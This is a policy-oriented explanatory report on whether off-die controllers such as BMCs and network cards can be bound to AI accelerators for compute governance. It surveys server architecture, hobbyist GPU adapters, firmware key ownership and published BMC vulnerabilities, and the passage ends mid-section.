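# Whether off-die enforcement can be bound to the AI accelerators it governs

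## What does it mean to bind an off-die controller to an AI chip?

AI accelerators are the processors used to train and run modern AI systems. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and people often call all accelerators GPUs. They have become a target for AI rules because they are physical objects, which can't be copied like data or algorithms, and because a handful of companies make nearly all of them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them would affect few other chips.

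A government might want to limit how many GPUs work on one model, or to confirm that an exported chip has not gone to a forbidden buyer. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes hardware-enabled mechanisms for such purposes, which are secure components in AI chips "or related hardware". Off-die enforcement puts the monitor or limit in related hardware outside the GPU's silicon. This off-die controller could be, for example, the server's management controller, its network card or a switch. An owner may be able to evade the controls by running the GPU without the off-die controller. Binding is any arrangement that makes the GPU stop working, work worse or attract notice when its intended controller is absent, replaced or altered.

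*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a system called flexHEG, which has two main components. A "guarantee processor" monitors how the GPU is used and checks that use against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects against physical tampering. The guarantee processor could be part of the GPU die, or it could replace a part that servers already contain, which would make it a form of off-die enforcement.

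### The parts of an AI server

A GPU's processing circuits are on a die, a thin piece of silicon. The die and the high-bandwidth memory beside it are mounted on a small board called a module. In Lenovo's technician guide, *Install the B200 GPU baseboard*, eight modules go onto one baseboard, a larger circuit board that connects them to the rest of the machine.

The DGX B300, an eight-GPU server, also has the other usual parts. NVIDIA lists two Intel host processors, which run the operating system and send work to the GPUs. Switch chips connect the eight GPUs to each other over a fast link called NVLink. Eight network interface cards (NICs) connect the GPUs to other servers, and two data processing units (DPUs), network cards with their own processors and software, handle storage and management traffic. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer that manages the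 hardware. It boots while the rest of the server is on standby, and it is the only part still available when fewer than three of the twelve power supplies work. On this model, the BMC sits on a replaceable plug-in card called the Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module (DC-SCM).

Larger systems spread the same parts across a rack. NVIDIA's current Vera Rubin NVL72, which the company says is in full production, joins 72 GPUs and 36 host processors. In the earlier GB300 racks, according to NVIDIA's *Node Configurations*, each compute tray holds four GPUs with their own host processors, NICs, DPU and BMC. The NVLink switches in these racks sit in separate trays.

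These parts differ considerably in what they could observe and block. Computation happens only on the die, so a rule enforced there could act on the workload directly. The die already contains small processors for housekeeping and security. Petrie and Aarne cite one account that each NVIDIA GPU has 10 to 40 of them. The module and baseboard carry the GPU's power and connections. A sensor there could measure power draw, which helps identify the type of workload and is difficult to falsify without physical modifications.

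Software on the host processor could record or refuse each job before it reached the GPU. The owner, however, can usually install different software.

The BMC has access to much less information. According to NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*, an administrator can use it to read temperatures, voltages, fan speeds, event logs and an inventory of parts. For each GPU, it provides an identifier, firmware versions and a count of retired memory pages. None of this shows what the GPU is computing. The BMC's control is coarse but considerable, since it can switch the server off, reset it and update its firmware.

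A NIC handles the data that a GPU exchanges with other servers, and could slow or block it. Petrie and Aarne point out that it can also read the GPU's memory through direct memory access. NVIDIA says that on the Vera Rubin NVL72, the DPU for the first time governs all network traffic into and out of a compute node, under policies that software on the host cannot alter. Switches outside the server could also observe and cut the traffic between machines. If a job fits on the GPUs inside one server, these network parts have far less traffic to observe or block.

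A separate "out-of-band" network connects the management hardware. In the cluster design that NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes, it links the BMCs of the servers and their DPUs, the switches, and the units that distribute power to the racks. It carries readings and commands and plays no part in the AI computation. According to NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, it is for devices that should be physically isolated from users, but the customer owns and manages the whole cluster. This makes sense for a company protecting its machines from the people who log in to them, but an outside regulator often wants to constrain the owner.

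### Why enforce rules outside the die

If a computation is easiest to observe and control from the die, the die is the natural place to enforce a rule on it. Petrie and Aarne agree that building the mechanism into the chip or its circuit board would give the best security and data access, but doing so takes a long time.

Their estimate adds two ranges. They guess that designers would need 1 to 4 years to add the change to all leading accelerator designs. After a new generation launches, the old one would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, a figure they draw from the research group Epoch AI's work on NVIDIA's installed computing power. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer begins active work. If a manufacturer began in December 2026, the old generation would stop being useful for frontier development between the summer of 2030 and late 2034.

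Neither range is firm. NVIDIA does not publish its design timelines, so the first is presented only as a rough estimate. The second depends on the stock of computing power continuing to grow quickly; if growth slowed, older chips would stay relevant for longer. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a separate estimate for on-chip mechanisms: 18 months to 4 years for development, then 4 more years for sufficiently widespread deployment. The total is 5.5 to 8 years, so the two estimates roughly agree.

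Old chips displaced from the frontier keep running, and no later design can add circuits to them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. It compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which include some form of off-chip verification. Such measures might cover chips that lack their own security features, though Koopmanschap and Barten call it an open question whether the measures could cover every case.

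Changes to the GPU's firmware, the low-level code that runs on the device, could also reach existing chips, but they would probably need substantial help from the chip's designer. A separate controller needs less help. It can also have a published design that is small and simple enough for outsiders to audit, which would matter to a country that did not trust the GPU's maker. Petrie and Aarne think retrofitted parts or new firmware could be in use within 2 to 4 years if integration proved straightforward, but they are unsure that it would. At the optimistic end, the time saved is less than two years.

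Petrie and Aarne favor the NIC for a retrofit because it sits on the main path for data between servers. The BMC's plug-in card would be easier to change, since the GPU's performance depends on it less, but parts that are easy for a regulator to add are often easy for an owner to remove. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Service Manual* lists replacing the BMC card among its ordinary service procedures, and Petrie and Aarne warn that retrofitted hardware may be easier to decouple from the accelerator than integrated hardware.

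### Genuine parts and tampered parts

An owner could try to escape a controller without leaving its slot empty, either by swapping in a lookalike or by replacing the firmware on the original. Hardware engineers have standard defenses against both.

They begin with a root of trust, the hardware that holds the keys and start-up code on which the rest of a device's security depends. If an attacker controls it, later checks provide little protection. A server can have several. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*, for example, lists one for the DGX B300's BMC and another for the firmware that starts its host processors.

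Secure boot is a start-up check that lets a device run its firmware only if the code has a valid cryptographic signature from the manufacturer. Devices with rollback protection also reject old versions, whose flaws may be public. An attacker with physical access can sometimes disrupt the check, for example by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right instant, though better chips have countermeasures.

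Secure boot keeps bad firmware off a device but gives an outsider no evidence of what the device is running. Attestation provides that evidence through a signed statement of the device's identity and current firmware. The device produces the statement in response to a fresh challenge, usually a random number, so that nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one. Two industry standards cover this process, SPDM for exchanging the statements and DICE for the keys behind them. A valid attestation is good evidence that a genuine controller with approved firmware exists, but it doesn't show whether that controller is attached to a particular GPU.

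Physical protection can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. Tamper-evident protection leaves lasting signs of interference, such as a broken seal, and works only if an inspector comes to look. Tamper-responsive protection uses sensors to detect an intrusion and trigger a reaction, such as erasing the secret keys or permanently disabling the chip. For flexHEG's secure enclosures, Petrie and Aarne choose between the two based on the purpose. Tamper-evident protection is enough to verify what an owner has done, provided the owner cares about being caught. A guarantee about future use requires tamper-responsive protection, because it has to hold even against an owner who openly breaks the rules.

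Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence, on the model of international nuclear inspections, rather than absolute tamper-proofing. This seems reasonable for a treaty whose members admit inspectors. Tamper evidence is much less useful for smuggled chips, because no inspector will visit them. CNAS also cautions that commercial hardware mechanisms are not typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

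### Three strengths of binding

With the weakest useful binding, someone notices when the controller is gone, but the GPU still computes at full speed. Petrie and Aarne suggest, for example, that each accelerator could send a frequent signal that all is well, and that someone should investigate when the signal fails to arrive. How useful this is depends on what can be done in response. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler had 2,400 AI chips installed in a Malaysian data center to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. A missing signal might have raised the alarm sooner, but it would not have recovered the chips.

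A stronger binding makes the GPU less useful without its controller. The chip might run more slowly, or lose its fast connection to other servers and so become a poor choice for large training runs. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for this middle course on the grounds that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and would disrupt other work on the same system. It is difficult to set a reduced level that is low enough to give the owner a reason to comply but high enough to keep the GPU useful. Petrie and Aarne face the same problem when they consider a minimum level of performance that no regulator could revoke.

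In the strongest form of binding, the GPU stops working without its controller. One way to arrange this is a lease, a time-limited permission to run that the controller must keep renewing. Something in the GPU itself must block it from running after the lease expires. This would also stop honest owners' GPUs when their controllers break, adding a source of failure to large clusters, where hardware faults are already routine. Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model, on 16,000 GPUs, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and the company attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware issues.

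A simple way to sort designs into these classes is to remove only the controller and see what stops working. Removing a power meter that only keeps a local log stops nothing but the log. If the meter sends its readings to an inspector, the inspector learns that something is wrong, which is the weakest form of binding. Without its NICs, a server loses its fast links to other machines, but the GPUs inside it may still work together over NVLink. If the GPU itself enforces a lease, the computation ends when the lease runs out. The same test applies to the other ways of escaping a controller, such as replacing it with a substitute or loading altered firmware.

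Even if a server won't start without its BMC, the BMC may not be bound to the GPUs. The requirement could come from the server's motherboard, in which case the GPU modules might work on another board that doesn't have it. A test of binding therefore has to check whether the GPUs also need the BMC outside their original server.

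## Can a GPU run without the management hardware around it?

Many data-center GPUs can run without the management hardware around them. People run them in desktop PCs, which normally have no BMC, and hobbyists have also done this with modules that NVIDIA made for its server baseboards. There is less evidence for recent modules, and the least for rack-scale systems.

### What a GPU needs in order to compute

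A GPU can depend on another part electrically, cryptographically or by convention. With an electrical dependence, the GPU physically needs what the part supplies, such as power, cooling or a data connection, but any equivalent supply will do. With a cryptographic dependence, the GPU requires proof, such as a signature, that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Only this kind of dependence lets the GPU distinguish a genuine controller from a good substitute. A conventional dependence is weaker, because the GPU can compute without the part, even though manufacturers normally ship and support them together.

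The data connection is usually PCI Express (PCIe), the standard link between a computer's processor and its add-in cards.

| Part | Does the GPU need it to compute? | Dependence | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Yes | Electrical | Any supply with the right voltage and capacity |
| Cooling | Yes | Electrical, in the broad sense | Any adequate air or liquid cooling |
| Data link to a host, usually PCIe | Yes | Electrical | A compatible slot or adapter |
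| Host processor with the GPU's driver | Yes | Electrical | For PCIe GPUs, many ordinary computers |
| Signed firmware | Yes | Cryptographic | Only firmware signed by the GPU's maker |
| Original baseboard | Not for V100 modules; unproven for newer ones | Conventional | Another board with the right connectors |
| BMC | Not for PCIe cards or V100 modules | Conventional | Nothing |
| A particular NIC or DPU | No | Conventional | Another network card, or none |

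The only cryptographic entry, which secure boot enforces, ties the GPU to its maker, not to the server. An owner can move a GPU without changing its firmware, so the signature remains valid on the new board.

Some GPUs check the power cable, which is outside the die. According to MiTAC Computing's *Nvidia H100 / L40 / L40s power connector*, an H100 card reads two "sense" wires in its power connector, which indicate how much power the cable can deliver. The card runs normally if the cable can deliver at least as much power as it needs. Supermicro describes a customer who put H200 NVL cards, which need 600 watts each, into a server with 450-watt cables. The server didn't detect the cards, and Supermicro advised the customer to fit 600-watt cables. A card that won't run without the right signal is close to what a binding requires, but this signal is only a voltage level that any suitable cable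 supplies.

Servers can also signal a GPU to slow down. Lenovo's *Install the SXM GPU board* warns that if the surrounding air is above 30°C, the system may put the GPUs on one four-GPU board into an emergency power reduction state. This seems to work the opposite way from the sense wires. The GPU slows when it receives the signal, so removing the part that sends it would presumably leave the GPU at full speed.

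### Ordinary cards

PCIe cards are the easiest GPUs to move, since they fit a standard slot and vendors sell them separately. Lenovo Press lists part numbers for H100 cards but marks the H100 module boards "CTO only", meaning that customers get them as part of a server configured to order.

Even a card that NVIDIA markets as half of a pair can work alone. ServeTheHome's *Can You Run the 94GB NVIDIA H100 NVL PCIe* tested an H100 NVL card without the second card that an NVLink bridge normally connects it to, and the system recognized it as usual.

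In desktops, the usual obstacles are start-up firmware and power. On NVIDIA's developer forum, ScottE told one user that the A100 was intended for servers, not consumer desktops, and pointed to a discussion of a PC whose start-up firmware didn't recognize the card. These problems can take time to solve, but they don't depend on whether a BMC is present.

### Modules on NVIDIA's baseboards

SXM is NVIDIA's format for GPU modules, and HGX is its name for the baseboards that hold them. An owner could get away from a server's BMC by moving the whole baseboard or removing a single module.

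NVIDIA designed the baseboard to go into other companies' servers. Norton and Ober's *HGX Form Factor Specification* (2022) describes the version for eight GPUs of the H100's generation. The buyer designs the tray and chassis. The board runs on about 54 volts, and the power cables may come from any source, including directly from a power supply. The specification requires one PCIe connection from each GPU to the host processors. Management signals use separate lines. Lenovo's *SXM5 PCIe switch board connectors* shows the same separation on a related board, which has a dedicated connector for GPU management.

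The specification does not require a particular BMC at the other end of the management lines, but it does not guarantee that the board will start with those lines disconnected. It is therefore better evidence that an owner could replace the BMC than that the board could run without one.

An owner who moves the whole baseboard keeps the fast connections between the eight GPUs, because the four NVLink switch chips are on the board. The board's own management controller would move too, so a limit enforced there would be harder to leave behind than one enforced in the surrounding server. The owner could still separate the GPUs from the controller. Four screws hold each GPU, and the specification notes that technicians need these screws to return faulty units. Lenovo's *SXM GPU replacement (trained technician only)* treats swapping a single module as a service procedure.

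A module on its own needs an adapter, a board that gives it power and a standard PCIe connector. The best evidence comes from the V100, a GPU from 2017. NVIDIA keeps the layout of the module's connector confidential, but *Reverse Engineering the Nvidia SXM2 Socket* (bbenchoff, 2025) worked it out from a Chinese adapter with a multimeter and calipers. The adapter worked even though it had no NVLink connector and left the PCIe slot's management lines unconnected. This is a fairly clean removal test because the sideband, the slow management wiring that a BMC would use to reach the GPU, was missing. *Solebox*, a related project by bbenchoff, attached a second-hand V100 module that cost about $300 to a small 16-core computer, which detected it.

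Several hobbyists went further in 2026:

- Cockfield (2026), in *Industrial GPU Adapted For The Desktop*, describes a V100 module that runs a language model in a home PC together with a gaming card, for about £200. The module's fan was initially as loud as a lawnmower.
- Cockfield (2026), in *Wrangling Datacenter GPUs Into A Desktop*, reports on a home-built card that holds two V100s, enough for a model with 26 billion parameters to fit entirely in GPU memory.
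- Downing (2026), in *Homelabber's $3,500 build straps four 32GB Nvidia V100s to a Lenovo mini*, covers a mini PC with four V100s that produced 285 tokens (word fragments) a second from a 27-billion-parameter model. The PC's original start-up firmware had room for only two of the GPUs, and the builder used an open-source replacement called coreboot.

These machines show that a module made for a server can do useful work in a computer its maker never intended it for, though none of them is a threat to anyone's export policy.

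There is much less evidence for newer modules. In the NVIDIA forum post *NVIDIA A100 (SXM4 → PCIe) won't POST when both 8-pin PSU cables connected*, Josh described an A100 module converted into a PCIe card. His desktop started with one power cable connected to the card's adapter, but not with both. He suspected missing wires in the cable, which would again be an electrical problem. He didn't report running any work on the GPU.

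An adapter for the H100 appeared in 2024 on Goofish, a Chinese online marketplace. Zuhair, in *SXM-To-PCIe Adapter Board Will Let Users Convert NVIDIA's Top H100 AI GPUs*, put its price at 114 yuan, or about $16. He estimated that the board could supply about 525 watts, while the module can draw up to 700. Nobody had tested it. One hobbyist who had adapted V100s reportedly tried to adapt an H100 and failed.

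Public evidence for single modules therefore gets weaker with each generation. Newer modules may need more from their baseboards, or the owners of expensive GPUs may have had less reason to experiment and publish the results. These cases don't show which explanation is right, so a regulator shouldn't assume that an H100 can't be moved to other hardware.

### Independent repair

Chinese repair firms have more experience with recent GPUs than the hobbyists do. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) reports that around a dozen firms were fixing advanced NVIDIA GPUs, mainly H100s and A100s. One repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room for 256 servers, where it reproduced its customers' data-center conditions. Another could handle up to 200 a month. Their work included diagnosing faults in circuit boards and GPU memory, and replacing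 broken parts. The first firm charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU.

NVIDIA cannot legally repair restricted products in China. A spokesperson told reporters that using them without approved hardware, software and support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". That claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that two other firms could together repair 700 chips a month. According to industry sources, a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. If only NVIDIA could fix GPUs, it could gradually disable those that had escaped control by refusing to repair them.

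The repair trade shows that people outside NVIDIA's network can take these machines apart, work on the boards and get them running again. Those are most of the skills an owner would need to remove or replace an off-die controller. The trade isn't evidence that an H100 runs without a BMC, since repair firms test GPUs in servers and presumably return them to servers.

### Open-standard modules

The main open alternative to SXM is the OCP Accelerator Module (OAM), a format from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs. AMD and Intel have both used it for AI accelerators. Because the connector's layout is public, someone building a different board would not have to trace it with a multimeter.

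The standard also encourages interchangeable servers. Norton and Ober published the HGX specification through the same group, partly so that other accelerator makers could use the chassis already built for NVIDIA's boards. They expected the next open baseboard standard, UBB 2.0, to include everything in the HGX specification. A controller in the chassis would thus be attached to a part that the industry has deliberately made replaceable.

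Well-documented examples of OAM modules running outside their usual servers are hard to find, so the argument that they can be moved relies on their published design. OAM accelerators could still have firmware that stops them from running on an unfamiliar board, because the open connector standardizes only the wiring and the manufacturer still controls the firmware.

### Rack-scale systems

In a system such as the NVL72, an owner can't simply remove a GPU and mount it on a cheap adapter, because the GPUs share trays and cooling with their host processors and depend on switches elsewhere in the rack for NVLink.

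There is no well-documented case of an NVL72 tray running outside its rack. On paper, a GB300-generation tray contains much of what it would need, including GPUs, host processors, network cards and a BMC, but someone would have to supply the power and cooling that the rack normally provides. It is also unclear whether the GPUs would start normally without NVLink switches to connect to.

The closest precedent is the GH200, an earlier product that joins one host processor directly to one GPU of the H100's generation. Vendors have built it into many kinds of machines. Supermicro's *ARS-111GL-DNHR-LCC* is a thin rack server whose only built-in network port belongs to the BMC, so a faster NIC must go in an expansion slot. Supermicro's *ARS-111GL-SHR* supports the plug-in DC-SCM card for management. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's first CPU+GPU chips come to AI workstation desktop PCs* describes GH200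 desktops from GPTshop.ai, starting at $41,500, with NVIDIA's DPU and NIC as options.

Someone has also converted a GH200 machine from liquid to air cooling. Tom's Hardware's *Developer gambles on obviously fake $8K Grace Hopper system* reports that a developer offered 7,000 euros for the machine, which ran on a 48-volt supply and no longer fit in a rack. These examples suggest that joining the GPU to its host processor doesn't tie it to a particular chassis, cooling system or network card, but they don't establish that the GH200 runs without a BMC.

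NVIDIA also sells the GB300 generation outside the rack. Its guide *Start Building AI on DGX Station* covers a deskside computer with a GB300 "Desktop Superchip", so the silicon can evidently run without 71 other GPUs around it. But NVIDIA controls the firmware and board design of its own desktop, so an outsider might find it much harder to run a tray taken from a rack.

### How much performance a moved GPU loses

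A single module on an adapter loses NVLink and has to rely on PCIe, which is slower. IT Creations' *Nvidia H100 SXM5 GPU* lists 900 gigabytes a second for NVLink and 128 for fifth-generation PCIe, counting both directions, so NVLink is about seven times as fast. The adapter on Goofish used fourth-generation PCIe, which is half as fast as the fifth, so NVLink would be about 14 times as fast as that adapter's connection.

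The module might also get less power. IT Creations describes the 700-watt limit as configurable, so the module might still run on a weaker supply. The PCIe version of the H100 is a rough guide to how much performance would remain. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists that card at 24 trillion double-precision operations a second, against 30 trillion for the module.

How much the slower link matters depends on the work. Inference (running a trained model) loses very little speed if the model fits on one GPU, because the link carries the model into memory once and then only short inputs and outputs. Filling 80 gigabytes of memory takes a little over a second on fifth-generation PCIe and about 2.5 seconds on fourth-generation. A ServeTheHome reader who runs a single H100 NVL commented that even third-generation PCIe was fine for AI work, though engineering simulations needed fifth-generation.

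Small fine-tuning jobs, which adjust an existing model, lose little for the same reason if they fit on one GPU. They can also run across several GPUs, because a common method trains only a small set of added parameters, perhaps 100 million, and the GPUs exchange updates only for those. At two bytes each, the updates total 0.2 gigabytes per step, which takes around a hundredth of a second to send over PCIe.

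Large training runs can lose much more. Tensor parallelism, a standard technique, splits every layer of a model across several GPUs, which must exchange and combine their partial results four times per layer in each training step. If eight H100s share a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, and process 16,384 tokens at a time, each exchange involves 0.27 gigabytes of results. With the usual method of combining them, each GPU sends 1.75 times that amount in each exchange, or about 1.9 gigabytes per layer over all four. If each GPU sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the computation for a layer takes 27 milliseconds.

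| Link | Transfer time per layer | Computation plus transfer | Time relative to NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 4 ms | 31 ms | 1.0 |
| PCIe, fifth generation | 29 ms | 56 ms | 1.8 |
| PCIe, fourth generation | 59 ms | 86 ms | 2.8 |

These figures are based on rated speeds and assume that the GPUs never compute and transfer data at the same time. Real systems partly overlap the two, and engineers can divide a model in ways that send less data, but PCIe transfers often run below their rated speed. The table therefore gives only a rough indication that training on moved modules would be inefficient but possible.

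An owner might recover part of the loss by building a better board. The public design files in pigeon-labs-stack's *v100-sxm2-reference* include plans for connecting two or four V100 modules by NVLink. An owner who moves a complete HGX baseboard avoids the loss among its eight GPUs.

### Whether tighter integration amounts to a binding

Defenders of off-die enforcement can reply that adapters for old modules matter little because the most capable GPUs increasingly come in racks. An owner who takes the GPUs out has to rebuild the power and cooling, and loses the connections that made the rack worth buying. This is a fair point about cost, since salvaged GPUs would be a poor substitute for a working NVL72 for someone who wants to train a large model.

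Rack integration ties the GPU to its host processor, cooling and NVLink switches, but the controller is a separate part. An owner can replace the controller and leave the rest of the rack intact, with no loss of GPU performance. The removal test concerns what happens when the owner removes only the BMC or NIC, so the drawbacks of taking GPUs out of the rack don't settle it.

Some GPUs might also never reach the controlled rack. Petrie and Aarne point out that someone could divert components from the supply chain before a manufacturer adds the monitoring hardware. Building the monitor into the die would make this harder, because the GPU and its monitor would leave the factory as one piece. Rack-level integration happens later, which leaves more opportunities for diversion.

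The cost of moving a GPU may also fall over time. Designing an adapter takes skill, but copies are cheap to make, judging by the price on Goofish. That listing appeared about two years after the H100's launch. If the board worked, it came while the H100 was still useful for frontier development, since the Epoch AI estimate that Petrie and Aarne cite is 2.7 to 3.9 years of further use after the next generation launches. Moving a rack-scale GPU would take more work, and a delay of four or five years could be valuable even if someone eventually succeeded.

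Integration would come closer to a binding if designers put the controller in circuits that the GPU electrically depends on, such as those that supply its power. Removing the controller would then stop the computation. But an owner could install a substitute that supplies power equally well, and repair firms in Shenzhen already routinely replace parts on GPU boards. Most owners wouldn't need to replace a BMC, since they could leave it in its slot and try to change its firmware.

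## Who controls the firmware and the network of a management controller?

The owner of a server almost always controls the network that its BMC uses, and may also control the BMC's firmware. Whoever holds the firmware's cryptographic keys controls it. The key holder can be the chip maker, the server maker, a cloud operator or the owner, and parts of the server industry have spent years making it easier for owners to take over the keys. An owner who has the keys can rewrite an off-die controller's rules without touching the hardware.

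### How a BMC checks its firmware

Many servers use the AST2600, a BMC chip from the company ASPEED. Engel (2019), in *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC*, describes a secure boot design for it, which an IBM team later built into OpenBMC, an open-source firmware project for BMCs. Each program checks the next one before running it:

1. In the factory, the manufacturer writes public keys into one-time-programmable memory, which nobody can later rewrite, and turns on secure boot there. Some chips store only a hash of the key, a short fingerprint that takes up less space.
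2. When the BMC gets power, permanent code in the chip loads a small first program and checks its signature against those keys.
3. The first program contains another public key, which it uses to check the main bootloader.
4. The bootloader checks the Linux kernel and its supporting files, then starts them.

The BMC also needs rollback protection. Supermicro says its BMCs check a rollback number as well as the signature before they accept an update.

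In Engel's design the BMC chip checks itself. Some servers instead use a separate chip, called an external root of trust, to do the checking. *Securing the Boot Process*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, explains how Google's Titan chip does this for a host processor. Titan sits between the processor and the flash memory that stores the processor's start-up firmware. It holds the machine in reset until it has tested its own memory, verified its own firmware and then verified the host's.

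An external root of trust can hold back a BMC in the same way. According to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, the BMC in the switch trays of its GB200 racks has an external root of trust that can sign measurements of both stored copies of the BMC's firmware. Measurements from Microsoft's root-of-trust chip, Cerberus, can validate BMC firmware in the Azure cloud. Using a separate chip makes a takeover harder to sustain, because an attacker who exploits a flaw in the running BMC must still get an altered firmware image past that chip to keep control after a restart.

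If the image fails the check, the BMC doesn't start. Whether the GPUs start depends on the motherboard, because this process doesn't involve them.

### Who may hold the keys

*Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* (Palmer, Visegrady and Osborne, 2018) defines the "firmware owner" as the party that controls what firmware may run on a device. This party may not have bought the device, and may not even possess it. It installs a key that the device uses to verify firmware, and usually lets others sign firmware by approving their keys.

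Different parties control the firmware in existing products. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip. Its chip maker writes the root keys into one-time-programmable memory during manufacturing, as OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* explains, and can include keys for particular customers. The server maker Supermicro signs the firmware for its own BMCs. Cloudflare, which runs a large network of servers, installs its own version of OpenBMC.

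| Key holder | Who can change the BMC's rules | Main difficulty for a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The chip maker and anyone it authorizes | A country that distrusts the chip maker would have to accept its firmware |
| Server maker | The server maker | Each of many server makers has its own firmware and keys |
| Cloud operator | The operator | The rules can constrain the operator's customers but not the operator |
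| Owner | The owner | The party under the rules can remove them |
| Regulator, or several parties jointly | Only the agreed signatories | The owner depends on outsiders for urgent fixes |

Researchers have already described arrangements like the last one. Palmer and colleagues work through a handover between two fictional states that distrust each other. The device records its current owner, its previous owner and a designated successor, and whether the previous owner may take it back. Ownership changes only on a signed command, and the scheme extends to commands that need several signatures. Petrie and Aarne want something similar for flexHEG, whose rules could change only if enough of the parties named in advance approved.

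The cryptography for a jointly controlled BMC therefore exists. The harder tasks would be persuading a company to buy thousands of servers whose management firmware it could not change, and setting up a body that could approve a security patch within days.

### Why owners are meant to have control

The Open Compute Project, the group behind OAM, aims to give owners control of their firmware. According to its *Open Platform Firmware*, the project's firmware effort is meant to let owners "own their firmware", and since March 2021 servers have had to support this to earn the project's badge. The group's secure boot requirements also call for a way to revoke or replace verification keys, and include the example of a customer's keys invalidating the supplier's.

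Security is one reason to use OpenBMC. Cloudflare says that OpenBMC lets it see what the firmware does and develop fixes faster than it could with closed firmware. In its slides, Cloudflare (2026) says it had no source code for part of the BMC image on an earlier generation of servers. From 2023 it bought servers with OpenBMC preinstalled, and it made versions for specialized machines, including GPU servers.

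Repair and resale are the other main reasons. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* explains that if a manufacturer burns an owner's key into a chip's fuses, the chip is permanently tied to that owner, and a refurbished server can't pass securely to a new owner without expensive help from the manufacturer. The group is adding a solution to Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip designers can build into their products. Caliptra ties the chip to an owner's key without burning in the key itself, by combining a secret unique to the chip with a small set of fuses, one for each change in the ownership state. The old and new owners don't have to cooperate, and the vendor can authorize an override if someone loses the credentials.

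*Securing the Boot Process* argues against leaving control of firmware signing with the manufacturer. Intel's Boot Guard fixes the key for a host's start-up firmware during manufacturing, and only Intel or the manufacturer can sign new versions. An owner who tries to install open-source firmware such as coreboot makes the board unusable. In 2018 a researcher also showed a flaw that let unsigned firmware run despite Boot Guard, so owners had given up control without getting reliable protection.

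These arguments assume that the owner needs protection, but a controller that enforces rules on the owner has to treat the owner as a possible attacker. If the owner holds the keys, the owner can remove the rules from the firmware without finding a flaw, and the firmware will still pass every check at start-up.

An option in Engel's design gives each side part of what it wants. It lets the owner replace the key for the main bootloader and the Linux kernel, but not the key for the first program. The replaceable key is in a small memory that accepts changes only when someone sets a jumper, a physical connector on the board. The BMC records the key and the jumper's position in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that can sign such records. An owner can therefore run different firmware, but an outsider who asks for attestation can find out. Someone would then have to decide whether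 the new firmware was a legitimate fix or an evasion.

Palmer and colleagues mention another split, in which the vendor's permanent keys control one portion of the firmware and the customer's keys control the rest. A regulator's portion could contain only the monitoring rules, so the owner could still repair the code for fans and remote access. This looks like the best compromise for a BMC used for enforcement, as long as flaws in the owner's portion can't be used to take over the regulator's.

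### Flaws in BMC firmware

An owner without the keys could look for a flaw. The best-known evidence on how hard that is comes from NVIDIA's offensive security team, which attacks products to find weaknesses before others do. The team examined MegaRAC, a BMC firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI), and DEF CON listed the team's talk for its August 2023 conference (*Breaking BMC*, 2023).

NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how a team without the source code reverse engineered a BMC firmware image, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. Some flaws exposed passwords, and others let a logged-in user read and change the memory of a running program. One let an attacker run code on the BMC without logging in. The team found the exploitation "not difficult" because the firmware lacked several standard defenses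 that make memory errors harder to exploit.

The team also used the BMC to access the host's operating system without a password, and confirmed that the BMC could turn off the host's secure boot. AMI patched the flaws and coordinated the fixes with its customers. NVIDIA published its own vulnerability notices at the same time, because many companies besides NVIDIA use the firmware.

A security flaw that works only after login is usually less serious than one that works before login. This difference mostly disappears when the owner is the adversary, because the owner already has the administrator's password.

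The study also points to a limit of secure boot. An exploit against running firmware can leave the stored image unchanged, so the next start-up check will pass and a signed measurement of the image will look normal. The owner might have to repeat the exploit after each restart, which is easy for someone who controls the building. But the study covered only one vendor's firmware, which lacked defenses that are standard elsewhere. A small controller designed for enforcement could be much harder to exploit.

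A series of flaws in Supermicro's BMCs is closer to an owner's situation, because the attacker is an administrator who uploads an unauthorized firmware image. NVIDIA's team found the original flaw, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) showed that the fix was incomplete and that other Supermicro products had a similar flaw. The flaws arose because the uploaded image itself listed which of its parts the BMC should check.

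One of the boards had a root-of-trust feature, but Ivanov found that its start-up check covered only the bootloader, so an altered kernel still ran. The board also accepted an older version of its firmware. Supermicro's next fixes failed too. It released working ones in January 2026, which Ivanov (2026) confirmed in *Have you patched?* after reviewing the code. Supermicro needed more than a year and three rounds of patches to get this one check right. Ivanov still objected that Supermicro had not replaced the signing keys and that, on one board, it had put the new checks in the BMC's main operating system, where an attacker with full control of the BMC might bypass them.

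Other findings suggest that the problem is widespread:

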